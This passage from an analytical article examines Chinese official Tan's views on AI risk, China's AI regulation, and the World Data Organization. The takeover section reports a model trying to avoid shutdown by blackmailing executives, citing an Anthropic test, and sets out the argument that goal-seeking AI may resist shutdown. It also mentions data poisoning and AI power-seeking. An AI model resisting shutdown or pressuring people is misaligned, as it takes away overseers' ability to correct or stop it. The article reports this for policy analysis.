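Besides waste, Tan warned in the 2018 lecture that people might lose control of AI, that the law was falling behind, and that China relied too much on American technology. He wanted laws, testing and research on AI's social effects, partly because he thought the industry could not develop well without them. He treated the idea that robots would soon rule the world as a popular mistake.

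China has since brought in many AI rules, but no available source credits Tan with any of them. He has a more direct role in international governance as chairman of the WDO.

### The two meanings of security

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian is a problem of *anquan*, and so is a foreign government's power to cut off China's supply of chips. Tan's English translators usually chose "security", but when he called for "secure, controllable, and reliable" AI, he probably had accidents in mind as well as attacks.

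Tan listed loss of control, legal confusion, moral and ethical disorder, and loss of privacy as safety risks. He did not explain how people might lose control of an AI system. Most of his examples were legal puzzles. He cited a European Parliament committee's proposal to treat the most advanced robots as "electronic persons" and Saudi Arabia's decision to give citizenship to a robot called Sophia. He asked whether AI systems should have legal status but did not answer. He also raised discrimination by AI, ownership of what it creates, traffic rules for driverless cars, and the ethics of connecting brains to computers.

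He gave no example of a threat to privacy. Face recognition cameras are an obvious one, but he counted face recognition and security monitoring among China's successes, and much of his own research was on surveillance. His list also omits autonomous weapons. He mentioned military AI as a field of international competition and recommended closer cooperation between China's military and civilian researchers.

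He was much more concrete about dependence on foreign technology. In April 2018 the US government banned American companies from selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, because it had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. ZTE relied on American chips and soon had to stop its main operations. The government lifted the ban in July, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion fine.

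Three months later, Tan told the legislators that the ban proved China needed "independent and controllable" technology, meaning technology that foreigners cannot cut off. He feared that China's AI industry could become hollow, with popular applications running on other countries' chips and software. American companies led in chips, servers, operating systems, open-source algorithms and cloud services. He wanted China to develop its own low-energy chips, machine learning platforms and large-scale data platforms.

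This warning has held up well. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China. But Tan did not discuss how the two kinds of security can conflict when a country wants to build quickly to avoid dependence but also has reason to test first to avoid accidents.

Moscow State University's notice of his 2023 talk and Xi'an Jiaotong University's digest of his 2025 lecture contain no statement on risk. His main later statement is an article of 8 June 2026 in the People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper. *Cai Qi Gets a New Job* (2026), an issue of the newsletter Tracking People's Daily, translates long extracts. Tan warned of biased algorithms, deepfakes, misuse of models and data poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful material in a model's training data. He argued that these problems now spread across borders through shared data, models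 and supply chains, so it is hard to decide who is responsible and who should fix them. The article is about data governance, and the extracts do not mention loss of control over AI.

### Between the angel camp and the devil camp

Tan told the legislators that opinion on AI's effect on society is divided between an "angel camp" and a "devil camp". The angel camp expects a fourth industrial revolution that will improve manufacturing, transport, education and medicine. The devil camp thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons and could start a third world war.

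He named nobody in either camp. Right after describing the devils, he cited *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report by researchers from 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge and OpenAI. The report is about people using AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda, and suggests ways to reduce the danger. It is closer to Tan's own position than to predictions of world war.

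Tan called AI a double-edged sword and quoted a Chinese saying that water can carry a boat or sink it. He wanted limits on where people use AI and rules for how they manage it, but his priorities leaned toward developing the technology. Only the last two of his eight recommendations concerned law and social effects, and he argued for faster lawmaking partly because legal gaps could hold back the industry. He ended by urging China to "run at top speed to win the Intelligence Era".

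### Machine takeover: Tan, Yao and Zeng

Tan called the prediction that robots would rule within 30 years a misconception. Two other prominent Chinese scientists take the dangers of advanced AI more seriously. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua University's College of AI, has warned of "existential risks" from large language models, according to Fu. Zeng Yi, who directs a centre for AI ethics and governance at CAS, fears that general AI will surpass human intelligence. In 2023 he also signed a public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

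Yao gave the example of a model that tried to avoid a shutdown by sending threatening emails to company executives. His example closely resembles a test that Anthropic published in May 2025. The testers invented the company and its emails, and left the model little choice except to accept its replacement or resort to blackmail. The test is evidence that a model can behave this way under pressure, but it gives little indication of how often models would do so in ordinary use.

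Tan's best argument is that fear of AI can mislead people as hype does, because both exaggerate what the technology can do. In 2018 no AI system was close to being able to take over anything, and nobody had good grounds for a confident prediction with a 30-year deadline. A legislator who expected robots to rule might have neglected discrimination and loss of privacy, which were already harming people.

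The case for Yao and Zeng's position does not depend on a deadline or on robots. An AI system pursuing a goal may resist shutdown simply because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. A more capable system would be better at resisting, and nobody has shown how to control one much more intelligent than its operators. Research on control may take many years, so a government that waits for proof of the danger could start too late.

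Tan was right to reject the prediction of an AI takeover, but that does not rule out the risk. He dismissed a takeover in a lecture that stressed how weakly AI reasoned, and AI now reasons far better. The Chinese authorities' position has also changed. In September 2024, the national cybersecurity standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that includes the possibility of a future AI seeking power and trying to take control from humans. Tan had listed loss of control as a danger in 2018, so he may now hold a similar view, but he has made no known statement on takeover since.

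### His proposals and what China has done since

Tan's proposals were mostly goals, and he seldom said who should carry them out.

| Proposal | Who would act | Details he gave |
|---|---|---|
| AI laws and an open, transparent supervision system | He named nobody, but his audience passes most Chinese laws | No regulator, penalties or priority uses |
| Technical standards and security testing | China in general | No particular tests or pass marks |
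| Research on social effects | "We" | Five subjects: national security, social governance, jobs, ethics and privacy |
| Public education about AI | "Relevant national departments", for schools | Courses, teaching materials, equipment and trained teachers |
| Sharing AI with poorer countries | China, alongside its Belt and Road programme of projects abroad | Asia, Africa and South America, but no budget or projects |

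China has made its AI rules piece by piece. Laws on data security and personal information took effect in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then issued rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, in 2023, generative AI. Under the labelling rules of September 2025, AI-made content needs a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file's data. Courts have also answered some of Tan's questions. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that a man owned the copyright in a picture he had made with an AI image generator.

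China has moved more slowly on a general AI law. The State Council included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but not for 2025. That October, the NPC Standing Committee instead amended the Cybersecurity Law, adding an article that supports AI research and calls for stronger ethics rules and safety supervision. China still had no general AI law at the end of 2025, and it is unclear how far work on one has advanced since.

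Separate rules are quicker to write and easier to change than one large law, but they can leave gaps. The 2023 rules on generative AI exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the public. A company could therefore build and use a very powerful model internally outside those rules, and loss of control could begin there.

Testing requirements are now much more specific than anything Tan proposed. In 2024 the cybersecurity standards committee told developers of public chatbots to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and set a pass mark of 90% for answers to a sample of them. The committee's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values". So in practice *anquan* also covers political control of what a chatbot says, which Tan did not mention when he called for security testing.

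His call for social research is harder to follow up, because he named no institution or programme. Many Chinese scholars now study AI's effects on work, and some are more pessimistic than he was. Fu cites Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who argues that the benefits of technical progress do not trickle down to employment. Tan listed jobs as a subject for study, but he also hoped that an "intelligence dividend" would make up for China's shrinking workforce.

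Tan has been able to act on his own advice about public education. He wanted it to correct both misunderstanding and panic about AI, and as Party secretary of Nanjing University he gave the opening lecture of its compulsory AI course. Beijing has also required at least eight hours of AI teaching a year in primary and secondary schools since autumn 2025.

Tan's proposal to share AI abroad was partly a criticism of rich countries, which he accused of monopoly, technological protectionism and trade bullying. China would instead offer poorer countries good, cheap AI on open platforms. Chinese companies have since released many of their models for anyone to download. The government has also promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it was still preparing to establish in June 2026, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation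 Organization* (2026). *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the organization's membership had grown from 29 to 38 by August.

This proposal is in tension with his warning about ZTE. A country that runs its hospitals on a Chinese company's cloud service depends on China much as ZTE depended on American chips. Downloadable models reduce this dependence because users can keep running them whatever the supplier does, but those users still need chips and engineers.

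### The World Data Organization

At the WDO's founding assembly in March 2026, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the main speech and read a message from Xi Jinping, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier calls for enhancing global data governance* (2026). The organisation said it had more than 200 members from over 40 countries. Companies made up nearly 70% of them, according to SESEC's *World Data Organization Launches in Beijing as “WTO for Data”*, a notice from a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Yang Jie, a former chairman of the state-owned phone company China Mobile, is secretary-general.

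The WDO is a non-governmental body and, as the law firm Alston & Bird points out, cannot pass binding standards for moving data between countries. Its nickname, the "WTO for data", is therefore misleading, since the World Trade Organization's members are governments and customs territories that have accepted binding trade rules. Under its charter, the WDO will collect different countries' data rules in one place, help companies comply with them, train people, certify skills and hold a World Data Congress. It told China Daily that it wants to be an influential global hub by around 2030 (Cheng, 2026, *China inaugurates World Data Organization in Beijing*).

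Tan presents the WDO as a way to revive economic growth. At the launch, he said that trade and investment were bringing diminishing returns while the digital economy was booming, and that making full use of data required "a globally recognized platform", according to CGTN's *World Data Organization launches in Beijing with over 200 members* (2026). The WDO would lower costs for multinational companies by encouraging common standards and would help developing countries use data in areas such as health care, education and energy.

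In his more political People's Daily article, he argued that poor countries supply raw data while a few rich countries and large companies keep most of the profit, and he urged countries to guard against "data colonialism". He accused the United States of defending its digital dominance in the name of freedom, and said the European Union was spreading its own strict rules abroad. Data rules do differ between markets, as he complained, and a company that works in several may have to store and report the same data in several ways. But China adds to these differences by requiring a government security assessment before companies there can send some kinds of data abroad.

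Tan wanted the United Nations and the WDO to help countries agree on common rules, and urged China to widen its "circle of friends". Tracking People's Daily describes this as Beijing's usual approach of winning agreement in smaller groups of countries and then taking it to the UN.

Critics see the WDO as a means of spreading Chinese influence. OODA Loop's *Why China's Push to Shape Global Data Rules Should Concern the United States* describes it as part of a strategy to rewrite the rules for the world's data in China's interest. Cory (2026) called it an "institutional inflection point" in testimony to a US congressional commission. In June 2026, the Jamestown Foundation focused on Tan himself in an article headlined "U.S.-Sanctioned United Front Figure Leads World Data Organization". "United front" is the Party's term for its efforts to win over people and groups outside it, and the Liaison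 Office where Tan worked does this in Hong Kong. His background is a fair reason to question the WDO's independence, though the sanctions were unrelated to data. Neither Tan nor the WDO is known to have replied.

The WDO's work since the launch partly supports the critics. On 17 September it set up committees for health care, shipping and trade, open-source data, energy, and cooperation with Southeast Asia, the news site TMTPost reported. Shanghai Data Group, a state-owned company, leads the shipping committee, which aims to get countries to recognise each other's electronic trade documents. Xinhua reported that the committee also hopes to produce a "Chinese solution" that others can copy.

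In November the WDO co-hosted its first international forum, at Wuzhen, with the Cyberspace Administration of China and the state-owned National Data Group. There it signed a cooperation agreement with the DONA Foundation, a Geneva-based body that coordinates a global system of permanent identifiers for digital objects. The two organizations plan to work together on data infrastructure, standards, new technology and training, according to 高. The WDO has not yet announced any finished standard.

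Its membership is also hard to assess. It had not published a full list at the launch, so outsiders could not tell how many members were Chinese companies or their foreign partners. In late October Xinhua put the total at "more than a hundred", compared with more than 200 in March. The reporters may have been imprecise or counted only some kinds of member, so the lower figure is not proof that anyone has left.
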